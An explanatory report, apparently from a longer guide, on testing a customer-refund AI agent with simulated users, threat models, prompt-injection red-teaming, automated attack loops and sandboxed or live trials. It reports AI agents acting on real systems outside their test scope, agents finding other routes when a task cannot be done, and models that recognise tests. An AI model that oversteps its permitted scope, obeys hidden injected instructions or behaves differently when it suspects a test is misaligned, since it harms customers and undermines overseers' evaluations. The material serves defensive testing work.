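An agent that always retries will pay the customer twice in the first version, and one that never retries will leave the customer unpaid in the second. To pass both, either the agent has to check the ledger before retrying or the payment tool has to recognise and ignore repeated requests. The tool-based solution is usually more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

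Stale data needs more care. Suppose the payment lookup returns yesterday's balance, which omits a refund from this morning. If the response includes a timestamp, the agent could have noticed that the balance was out of date. If neither the response nor any other tool reveals the problem, even a perfect model would pay the refund twice, and the company should fix the tool instead of the prompt.

Insurers have begun to take an interest in such tests. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers carry out or require performance evaluations, red teaming and, where applicable, chaos testing, which deliberately disrupts parts of a running system. Chaos testing of the refund agent should use a running copy of the system, since a fault in the live one could leave customers without their money.

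### Simulated users

An email is enough to test the agent's first action, but many refund requests turn into conversations. A fixed script fails when the agent asks a question the script's writer did not expect. Testers therefore often use a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer.

In tau-bench, the simulated user receives a goal and a few instructions, such as revealing information gradually and not making things up. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compares simulated customers with real purchase outcomes, the simulated user ends the conversation only once it has achieved its goal. A real customer may give up before then. Testers can instruct the simulated customer to leave after a second request for evidence, but they have to guess how patient real customers are.

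A successor, tau2-bench, also lets the simulated user act on the environment it shares with the agent (*UserProxyBench*, 2026). In a refund test, for example, the customer could have her own tool for uploading a photograph or confirming her identity, and the agent would have to get her to use it.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well simulated users stand in for people. They recruited 451 participants to play the customers in 165 tau-bench tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, up to 77.8% of the time. Testing with simulated users could therefore overstate how often an agent succeeds with people.

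In the earlier study, Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. They first ran their agent five times on each retail task with a simulated user, and picked three tasks at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. About 40 people in most groups, drawn from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, then tried four of these 18 tasks each. The researchers measured how far the two sets of results differed:

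calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success with peopleᵢ − success with simulated usersᵢ|

The sum runs over the six levels of difficulty, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at each level. The agent's success rate averaged exactly 50% with simulated users, because of how the researchers chose the tasks, and 45.2% with American participants. The calibration error was 15.1 percentage points, but the averages differed by only 4.8 points because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time.

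How the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the first gap. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, which would make the task look impossible. The second gap is harder to explain this way. Tasks picked for middling scores would normally drift towards the average for all retail tasks, about 68%, but the agent's success rate with people was much lower.

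The choice of simulated user also affects test results. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the same agent's success rate across all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They could not tell whether the rate was higher with Sonnet 4.5 because that model was more capable or because it had seen the tasks in training. A refund company that switched to a newer simulated user between two tests could mistake a higher success rate for an improvement in its agent.

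Both studies also recorded how simulated customers behave. In the figures from Zhou and colleagues below, the simulated user is GPT-4o.

| Measure | People | Simulated users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer messages that are short | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Customer messages that are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Customer messages that try a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | Zhou and colleagues |
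| Customer messages with a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Failed conversations where the agent was at fault | 24.5% | 48.9% | Seshadri and colleagues |

The last row comes from only 45 failed conversations of each kind, which the researchers read themselves. The user was the main cause of 62.2% of the failures with people, for example by misunderstanding the task or carrying out only part of it. Real customers make the same mistakes, so the refund agent needs to notice when someone has given the order number for the toaster instead of the kettle. Simulated customers will seldom give it practice at this.

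Attempts to make simulated users more lifelike have had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues report that telling the model to be less polite reduced the error for the groups it had represented worst. Zhou and colleagues wrote a longer prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

Another option is to train a model to play users, but researchers disagree about what the results mean. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites work by Naous and colleagues in which assistants looked substantially worse when tested with models trained on real users' messages, and attributes this to greater realism. Zhou and colleagues also saw lower success rates with four specialised models, below even the rate with people, but they attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated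 instructions. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. A poor result with a specialised simulated user may therefore be weak evidence about the agent's ability.

Simulated users can also spoil a test that the agent passes. *UserProxyBench* reports that the simulated user broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of successful runs, and that the most common violation hardly affected the agent's score. In the kettle case, the customer might mention yesterday's phone call in her first message. The agent would then check for a pending refund and pass, but the testers would not learn what it does without that hint. They need to check the customer's side of the conversation, either by reading it or automatically, and rerun the conversations where the simulated customer broke its instructions.

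### Cases that nobody imagined

The main objection to synthetic cases is that they repeat the assumptions of the person or model that generated them. In all 11 cases in the table, the person asking for the refund bought the item. A customer who received the kettle as a wedding present is missing from the table and would also be missing from the full set of 243 combinations. A set of 1,000 refund emails written by a language model has the same limitation on a larger scale, especially if the agent runs on the same model, because the generator and the agent may then share assumptions about what a normal request looks like.

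Testers can base synthetic inputs on real incidents. If the agent once refunded an order after the customer's bank had already reversed the card payment, testers can rebuild that case and vary the amount, the timing and the wording. At least one of the resulting cases is known to have happened, unlike most invented cases. Testers can also start from incidents at other companies. However, this method mostly tests for failures similar to known ones.

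Comparing synthetic inputs with real traffic can show where the generator has gone wrong. Zhou and colleagues score each feature of customers' messages on a scale from 0 to 100, where M is its rate among simulated users and H its rate among people:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

The rates for GPT-4o in the table give scores of 48 for politeness and only 7 for short messages. The overall index, which combines such scores with measures of outcomes and ratings, was 76.0 for the best simulated user and 92.7 for groups of people scored against one another. The refund company could run the same comparison between its generated emails and last month's inbox. A low score is a clear warning, but a high score is weaker evidence that the emails are realistic, because the formula compares overall rates and ignores which features occur together. Realistic style also does not guarantee realistic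 results, as the failed prompt showed.

Using several generators reduces the effect of quirks specific to one model. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* cites research in which the same behavioural instructions produced obvious signs of role-play in 0% to 19.4% of responses, depending on the model. But using several generators will not remove a bias they share. Most of the general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tried made the agent look better than it was with people, so averaging their results would have left much of the error in place.

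Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. The refund company might simulate 2,000 conversations and have 100 people repeat some of them. But paid participants are still acting, and they may be more patient than customers and less inventive than thieves because they don't have $120 of their own at stake.

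### NIST's draft framework

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a general method for designing assessments of this sort around an organisation's own objectives. NIST published the draft, numbered AI 200-2, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In a "TEVV-Athlon", an AI system goes through a set of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

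The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages, which the refund company might carry out as follows:

1. **Articulate and organize.** The company decides what it needs to know, for example whether the agent can safely pay customers who contact it only by email.
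2. **Define and construct.** It settles what counts as a safe payment and builds the cases, perhaps the 11 combinations, the two timeout tests and a set of simulated conversations.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the agent through them and collects the results.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It works out what the results support, and where the evidence is too thin to support anything.

Because of this flexibility, two companies that both follow the framework may get results that can't be compared. It also lets each company choose its own test cases, so the tests may miss problems the company hasn't thought of.

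According to Marks, a risk consultant, NIST warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people aim for it. Engineers who can see the 11 cases could adjust the refund agent's prompt until it passes all of them, without making it any safer on the other 232 combinations. NIST recommends using several complementary methods and including tests in real-world conditions. Marks would also have managers ask what any evaluation did not test, which at the refund company would include wedding presents.

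## Adversarial inputs

In adversarial testing, people or programs play a thief who studies the refund agent's replies to work out which lie to try next. The simulated customers described so far may be curt or confused, but they don't do this. An attack's success rate depends heavily on what the testers allow the attacker to do, so it is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker.

### Describing the attacker

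Security specialists call this description a threat model. It states who the attacker is, which of the agent's inputs they control, what they know, how many tries they get, and what counts as success. The refund company needs at least two:

| | Dishonest customer | Thief using an attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Who they are | A real customer with a verified account | A stranger who has found someone else's order number |
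| What they control | Their own messages, photographs and receipts | The contents of one PDF receipt, including text that people can't see |
| What they know | The published refund policy and the agent's replies | The same, and that software reads the attachments |
| Tries | Three or four claims before staff look at the account | Hundreds of emails from new addresses |
| Success | A refund the customer is not owed | Any payment on the order, or any of the real customer's details |

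An agent's handling of a dishonest customer is hard to test because the agent can verify her identity, stay under $200 and follow the policy, yet still refund her for a working kettle that she keeps. Testers have to decide beforehand what the agent should do with the information it has, such as ask for a photograph.

An attacker can also send a refund agent several messages in one conversation. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with attacks that used several messages. The success rate against the same model differed by as much as 55 percentage points, and longer conversations raised the rate for some models and lowered it for others. A test that uses only single emails would therefore be a poor guide to how the agent handles a longer exchange with an attacker.

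A malicious attachment can also reach the agent through an honest customer. For example, a dishonest marketplace seller could hide instructions in an invoice, and the customer might forward it without noticing them. Because the customer reads the agent's reply, the attack works best if the reply looks normal. In most of the scenarios in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also gave the user a reply that concealed it.

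Dziemian and colleagues assume an attacker who controls a fixed part of one email, file or web page, sees the whole conversation up to that point, knows exactly which action to trigger, and gets a single turn. Real attackers usually know less, so the researchers regard their measured success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. This is questionable because the rates are averages over participants of very different skill, and an expert could do better.

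Knowledge of the agent does help attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that an automated attacker's success rate against one defence rose from 76% to 95% when it knew how the defence worked. A stranger writing to the refund agent sees only its replies, but a former employee might know its prompt. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system, so that the result does not depend on the defences staying secret.

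### What the success rate counts

People use "attack success rate" for at least two different quantities, neither of which is the agent's failure rate on ordinary requests:

rate per attempt = successful attempts / all attempts

rate within k attempts = scenarios where at least one of the first k attempts succeeds / all scenarios

Suppose testers try 50 attacks in each of 20 refund scenarios, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts produce a payment. The success rate per attempt is 3%. If all 30 successes came from two scenarios, at least one of the 50 attacks worked in 10% of scenarios, and the company has two problems to fix. If they came from 15 scenarios, that figure is 75%, and the agent is weak in most of them.

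The share of attack attempts that succeed can be much lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate of any model, but participants got at least one attack through in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the model's results on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The lower observed figures suggest that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others.

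An average over different goals can mislead too. In January 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how often attackers could make an agent carry out five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate of 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% after 25 attempts. But both the success rate and the potential damage varied widely between tasks. The refund company should therefore report payments to strangers separately from lesser failures, such as revealing a delivery date.

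### Lists of known attacks

The easiest adversarial test is to replay attacks that have worked before, on this agent or on others. Testers can run the same list after every change and compare the results, so the list works well as a regression set. But it contains only what earlier attackers found, and the model's developer may have trained the model on the same attacks.

CAISI tested an agent in AgentDojo, a public test environment in which agents come across data containing an attack while working on ordinary tasks. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.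 The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments, although they weren't designed for them.

Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get round a model's safeguards). Most of the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. Nasr and colleagues chose a type of attack suited to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One model trained to resist injections had let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but 96% of the new ones. Each defence was tested on its own, so the results don't show how several would perform together with strict permissions.

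The pattern still held in 2026. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a test of seven agents on 1,024 web-browsing tasks. Each attack started from a fixed text, which an automated attacker could then revise, for up to 64 attempts in all. The figures below are the rounded percentages of tasks in which the attack succeeded.

| Agent's model | Fixed attack | Revised attack, all goals | Revised, corrupting the answer | Revised, changing something |
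|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 31 | 41 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65 | 81 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 79 | 86 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 93 | 97 | 84 |

Some of the increase must come from having 64 attempts instead of one, so the table does not isolate the effect of revising the attack. It does show that a fixed list of attacks can rank models in the wrong order. GPT-5.5 looked about four times as resistant as Sonnet 5 to the fixed attacks, but the revised attacks succeeded twice as often against GPT-5.5 as against Sonnet 5. The last column is the most relevant to the refund agent, because a payment changes the company's records. Sonnet 5 was far more resistant than GPT-5.5 in that column too.

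The usefulness of a list of attacks depends on which models those attacks have beaten. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that beat a robust model are therefore the most useful, but they are hard to get. To prevent misuse, the researchers published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. An agent built on a leading model could pass a test with those 95 and still be easy to fool with other attacks.

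### Automated search

An automated attacker starts where a list stops. Nasr and colleagues describe most such attacks as a loop with four steps:

1. **Propose.** A program, usually a language model, writes several candidate inputs.
2. **Score.** The testers' system sends each one to the agent and measures how close it came to the goal. For the refund agent, a run in which the agent opens the payment tool and then stops would score higher than an immediate refusal.
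3. **Select.** The program keeps the most promising candidates.
4. **Update.** It uses the results to decide what to try next, and goes back to the first step.

The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. As with replay, the testers run it on a copy of the refund agent with a stand-in payment tool.

In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported one of the strongest prompt injection attacks so far, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. In each of 100 invented scenarios, a swarm of 16 AI agents tried to make another model take a harmless action unrelated to its task. In one scenario, the goal was to make a model that was booking a tutoring session record someone's blood pressure. The agents worked in eight teams, shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Each agent could try 20 attacks per scenario,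 for a total of 320.

Harmless goals test whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source when it can't rely on recognizing danger to refuse them. An attacker may therefore find these goals easier to achieve than an unauthorized payment. But Kurakin and colleagues point out that harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. For example, if a hidden instruction got the refund agent to change the contact address on an order, a later email from the new address would appear to come from the real customer.

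The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the swarm succeeded, calculated from the resistance rates that Kurakin and colleagues report.

| Defending model | Swarm of Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 tries | Swarm of Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Swarm of Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 66 | 90 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 99 | 99 |

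More capable attackers succeeded more often against every model, and extra attempts raised the success rate wherever it could still rise. Remembering earlier successes also helped. The Argon swarm succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios without this memory, and in 95% when it could save each success and reuse the idea in later scenarios. A thief who has found one way to get money out of the refund agent would have the same advantage.

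For these tests, the researchers switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. In a smaller comparison, they left the defences on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with a version of the swarm built on GLM-5.3. The swarm succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios with only 25 tries in each, while the one publicly available attacker they could run succeeded in 2. Most researchers do not release their attack tools, for fear of misuse, so a company that relied on the public tool would be testing against a much weaker attacker than the best in the literature.

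Another approach is to train a model specifically to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace et al., 2026) describes one that OpenAI trained against a changing population of defending models, using about as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this type. Its attacks reliably succeeded against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6 to resist such attacks.

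### Human testers

People can invent approaches that no program would propose, and they understand what a refund policy is for. Most of the evidence on what people can do comes from public competitions.

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran the largest public red-teaming competition for AI agents in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents based on 22 models, in 44 simulated workplaces that included finance, healthcare and customer support. More than 62,000 attempts got an agent to break its rules, and participants eventually got every model to misbehave in every way they tried.

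That is about 3.4% of attempts. The researchers report an overall rate of 12.7% because they divide by user sessions, which can presumably contain several attempts. By the same measure, attacks in direct messages from the user succeeded 5.7% of the time, and instructions hidden in other material succeeded 27.1% of the time. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where direct messages succeeded 4.2% of the time and hidden instructions 36.8%. The scenarios for the two kinds of attack were not identical, but the results suggest that the refund company should test attachments at least as thoroughly as the email text.

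Dziemian and colleagues analysed a later, smaller competition that focused on hidden instructions. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such events because human attackers keep looking for new methods after models have learned to resist the old ones.

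In 2025, people were better than programs at finding successful attacks. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues found that their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and their human participants in all of them. The comparison somewhat favoured the humans because it combined the results of more than 500 competition entrants. By July 2026, Wallace and colleagues had reported that OpenAI's trained attacker found more successful attacks than human testers. Kurakin and colleagues think human testing is close to its limit against the strongest models, some of which resist more than 99% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's competition.

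The refund company still has good reasons to use human testers. A program searches for the outcome its designers specified, while a person might notice other problems, such as the agent changing a delivery address for anyone who asks politely. In tests of a consumer assistant described on Mondaq, the testers used only the product's ordinary chat window to gain full control of the computer it ran on, with the agent carrying out most of the attack.

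Before they started, the testers agreed on which accounts they would use, what data they could access, which actions they must not take, when to stop, and how to report anything urgent. At the refund company, this might mean using invented customers and orders, staying out of real customers' accounts, and stopping as soon as any real money moves.

### Current rates for leading agents

The 2025 rates are now mostly of historical interest. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes July 2026 results on Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark. The results show how likely an attacker was to succeed within 15 attempts.

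| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%.

Surprisingly, GPT-5.6 did little better than its predecessor on this benchmark, even though OpenAI trained it against the company's strongest automated attacker and considers it the most resistant OpenAI model. Resistance to one attacker may carry over only weakly to another, though the benchmark may also fail to measure whatever improved.

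Gemini 4 Argon's attack success rate varied widely with the test. It was 2.3% within 15 attacks on Gray Swan's tracker and 34% against the Google DeepMind swarm. The swarm had more than 20 times as many tries, could adapt its attacks, and pursued harmless goals against a model without its outer defences. Both figures are correct, but neither predicts how often a thief would get money from a refund agent built on Argon.

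Developers also differ in what they publish about their tests, according to VentureBeat's comparison of four companies. It reported that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent, then running on Opus 4.8, about 31% of the time without its safeguards. A company comparing models should check whether each published rate is for the model alone or for the model with its safeguards on.

### Weaknesses around the model

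Attackers may not need a clever message if the system around the model is badly set up. The security team at NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, spent six months in 2026 attacking agents that ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that are always on. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes four weaknesses that kept recurring:

- **Open access.** Some agents held one person's credentials but obeyed anyone on the company's network.
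- **Tools that can run any code.** An attacker who influences the agent's output can then run commands on its computer.
- **Unrestricted internet connections.** These let an attacker send data out or control the agent's computer directly.
- **Readable secrets.** Passwords and access keys sat in places where the agent could read them, and testers sometimes persuaded it to reveal them in the chat.

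The post gives no counts, so it can't show how common each weakness is. It also recommends NVIDIA's own software as one way to isolate agents, although the general advice does not depend on that software.

NVIDIA treats access control as the first line of defence, and its testers found that agents were much harder to attack when they ignored unauthorised users. The refund agent cannot use this defence fully because any customer must be able to email it. It can still limit what each sender can access, for example by having the order tool open only the verified customer's orders.

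The most common precaution NVIDIA's team encountered was an instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking its inputs or outputs. The team could reliably bypass both. The testers in the Mondaq account also found that many products relied on written instructions instead of enforced limits, and that one agent could edit the file containing its own instructions. A challenge test of the refund agent should therefore establish where each rule is enforced, because a payment tool that rejects payments over $200 gives much more protection than a prompt that forbids them.

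### When no attack succeeds

One unauthorized payment during an adversarial test is enough to prove that an agent is vulnerable, but no single result can prove that it is secure. Nasr and colleagues argue that the most testers can do is try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail.

The Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini 4 Argon against swarms of three weaker models, Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash. In their main comparison, none of the three succeeded in any of the 100 scenarios, with 150 tries in each. A swarm of Argon agents succeeded in 13 scenarios with the same number of tries. Someone who had tested only the weaker models would have had thousands of failed attacks as misleading evidence that Argon was robust.

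Stopping a test too early can be just as misleading. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated campaigns of 500 rounds that tried to extract secrets from chatbots. The strongest defences that relied on a model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely, so a 200-round test would have missed these failures. In the competition analysed by Dziemian and colleagues, the number of successful attacks against each model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

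The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to Anthropic, no attack on Claude Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. This is an improvement on earlier models, but the result applies only to one kind of agent and to the attackers Anthropic used, with the effort they put in. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on the same model succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

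A test report on the refund agent should therefore include the threat model in its conclusion. For example, it could say that two experienced testers who knew the prompt sent 600 emails over five days and obtained no payment. The company could defend that statement, but not the broader claim that the agent is secure against prompt injection. The details also let readers judge whether a thief might try harder. A thief could afford to send far more than 600 emails if each costs almost nothing and a successful one is worth $199.

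### Limits that don't depend on the attack

A company can't list every possible attack, but it can limit what its agent is able to do and check those limits without knowing which attack will come. For example, a payment tool can reject any refund above $200, any second refund for an order, and any payment to a card other than the one the customer used. It can also confirm the customer's login itself rather than relying on the agent.

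Testers can check each rule by sending forbidden requests straight to the tool, with no language model involved. If the tool never reads the email, the attacker's wording can't affect it. Testers can also simulate an attacker who has complete control of the model by replacing it with a short program that requests the most damaging actions they can think of, then checking which ones the tool allows. Under the rules above, such an attacker could at worst refund $120 to the card that paid for the kettle. The company would lose money, but the attacker would gain nothing and so would have little reason to try.

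Experiments give this approach some support. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a system that controls an agent's permissions from outside the model. A standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time, and one designed to get round Progent succeeded 2.6%. The researchers call the contrast with defences inside the model suggestive rather than conclusive, because they tried only one attack designed for Progent, which they wrote by hand. In the 500-round campaigns, a filter that checked the chatbot's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That result alone is open to the same objection as any other run of failed attacks, but a company can also examine how a filter works to see what it will block.

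Giving the agent less to decide also makes attacks less likely to succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026) compared tasks that left the choice of action to the agent with tasks that specified it completely. In simulated banking with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open tasks and 13.9% of the time on the most specific. Telling the refund agent to check one order against the policy should therefore be safer than telling it to do whatever the customer's email requires.

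Some defences do more harm than good. In another AutoDojo experiment, a detector that screens for injections cut the success rate of fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero, but newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The detector also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. After adding any defence, the refund company has to rerun its honest cases to check that it isn't refusing thousands of customers to stop a few thieves.

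The code that enforces limits can also contain mistakes, and a limit on payments doesn't stop the agent from revealing a customer's address in a reply. NVIDIA's testers extracted credentials through the chat even where the network blocked every other route. Limits help least against a dishonest customer whose request follows the rules. If she has verified her identity, her claim is under $200 and the money goes back to her own card, every rule in the payment tool allows the refund. The company can cap how much she takes, but only tests of the agent's judgement will show how often it approves false claims like hers.

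## Running and grading the tests

Testers have to let the refund agent handle false claims to find out how often it approves them, so they need a setting where its mistakes do little harm. They can use a separate copy of the system, a copy that receives live traffic but cannot act on it, or the live system with marked test accounts.

### Three places to run a test

Testers can use a separate copy of the agent that has the live agent's model, prompts and permissions, but invented customers and a stand-in payment tool. They can attack the copy thousands of times, reset its records after each run, and set up rare events such as a payment that times out. In TechTarget's *AI agent security*, the analyst Lian Jye Su recommends continuous evaluation and red teaming in copies that closely resemble the live system.

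The test copy can drift from the live system without anyone noticing. Its refund policy may be a month old, or its stand-in payment tool may accept a second refund that the real tool would reject. Testers can check for such differences by running 50 recent, ordinary requests through the copy and comparing its actions with the live agent's. If someone made the copy by duplicating the live configuration, it may also still hold the live payment password and be able to issue real refunds. Before the first run, testers should have the copy attempt a $1 refund on a company-owned order and confirm that the real ledger has not changed.

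A shadow test sends each live request to two agents. The live agent handles it as usual. A copy reads the same request and decides what to do, but a filter blocks its payments and replies. The copy receives real requests in their real proportions, along with current orders and balances, which a replay of old records has to reconstruct. But shadow tests share replay's branching problem because the customer sees only the live agent's replies, so the tests are most reliable for the copy's first action.

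The filter has to block every action with side effects, including ones that are easy to miss. Looking up an order usually changes nothing, but an identity check might text the customer a code. If both the live agent and the copy run the check, the customer gets two codes and may suspect fraud. The copy also handles customers' personal data, so it needs the same protection as the live system.

Only a test on the live system includes the real payment tool, the payment provider's fraud check and the staff who approve large refunds. The company opens accounts for invented customers, places orders with its own cards, and emails the agent to claim refunds. Such a test could reveal that someone had set the live limit to $2,000 by mistake while the copy still had the correct $200. It is also the riskiest option, because the money is real and the agent might mistakenly refund a real customer's order.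 If the agent has a memory, what it stores from conversations with an invented fraudster may affect how it treats honest customers later.

Given these risks, most of the tests should run in the separate copy. The refund company might run 2,000 cases there, shadow the live agent for a week, and finish with 30 cases on the live system, chosen to test the parts that the copy replaces.

### Safeguards for a live test

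A live test should prompt the agent to take only actions that the company can undo. The company can recover a refund sent to its own card, but it cannot take back an email that gives a stranger someone's address. Tests of whether the agent discloses personal details should therefore use invented details.

Each test identity needs its own email address, orders and card, so that staff can remove all its records from the accounts. The finance team should be able to see the mark that identifies it as a test, but the agent should not, because it might treat a customer called "Test User 14" differently from a real one.

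A spending cap should be built into the payment tool because, as Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told TechTarget, "instruction is not containment". Paying each of 30 test accounts the $200 maximum once would cost $6,000, and a faulty agent might pay some of them repeatedly. A $1,000 cap across all the test accounts limits that loss however the agent behaves. The cap does not cover mistaken payments to real customers, so the tool also needs an hourly limit on the number of refunds.

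The stop procedure specifies who can halt the test and which events require them to, such as any payment outside the test accounts. That person should be able to suspend the agent's access to the payment tool directly, because a misbehaving agent may ignore a message telling it to stop. Testers should check that they can suspend access before they start the test.

The fraud and finance teams and the payment provider need to know the test dates and accounts. Otherwise they may freeze the accounts or spend a day investigating a fictitious thief. If the test also covers the staff who approve large refunds, only their manager should know in advance. The company should also settle beforehand how long testers keep the evidence. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on buying such tests, lists this among the usual terms of a penetration test.

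In 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity tests acted on real systems outside the tests, in several cases because an environment that was supposed to be sealed had internet access. Anthropic responded by asking outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, state the permitted scope in the prompt, and use a monitor that ends any run that goes outside that scope (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

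Solvable tasks matter because an agent that cannot complete a task as intended will often look for another way. Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. Its models' prompts had wrongly said there was no internet access, which may have led the models to doubt that the systems they reached were real. For the same reason, a prompt for the refund agent should never say that payments are simulated. The agents in these incidents were working without their usual safeguards, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often an ordinary business agent would behave this way.

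Testers sometimes discover a fault in the test environment months after a run. SC Media therefore suggests that every evaluation should leave a record of which version ran, how it was configured, and who approved it, like the record engineers keep when they change a live system. Finding the affected runs can be hard even with good logs. Anthropic missed a set of transcripts in its first search, and in August it found another incident in them, from January.

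### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A refund agent might notice that an order number is 12345, that a receipt is dated tomorrow, or that the customer's story mentions every exception in the refund policy. If it then behaves more carefully than usual, the test will understate how often it fails. The test can also overstate failures, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may take a risk on the grounds that nobody can get hurt. Constructed tests are the most prone to this problem because their details are invented.

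In 2025, Needham and colleagues made an early systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from evaluations. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

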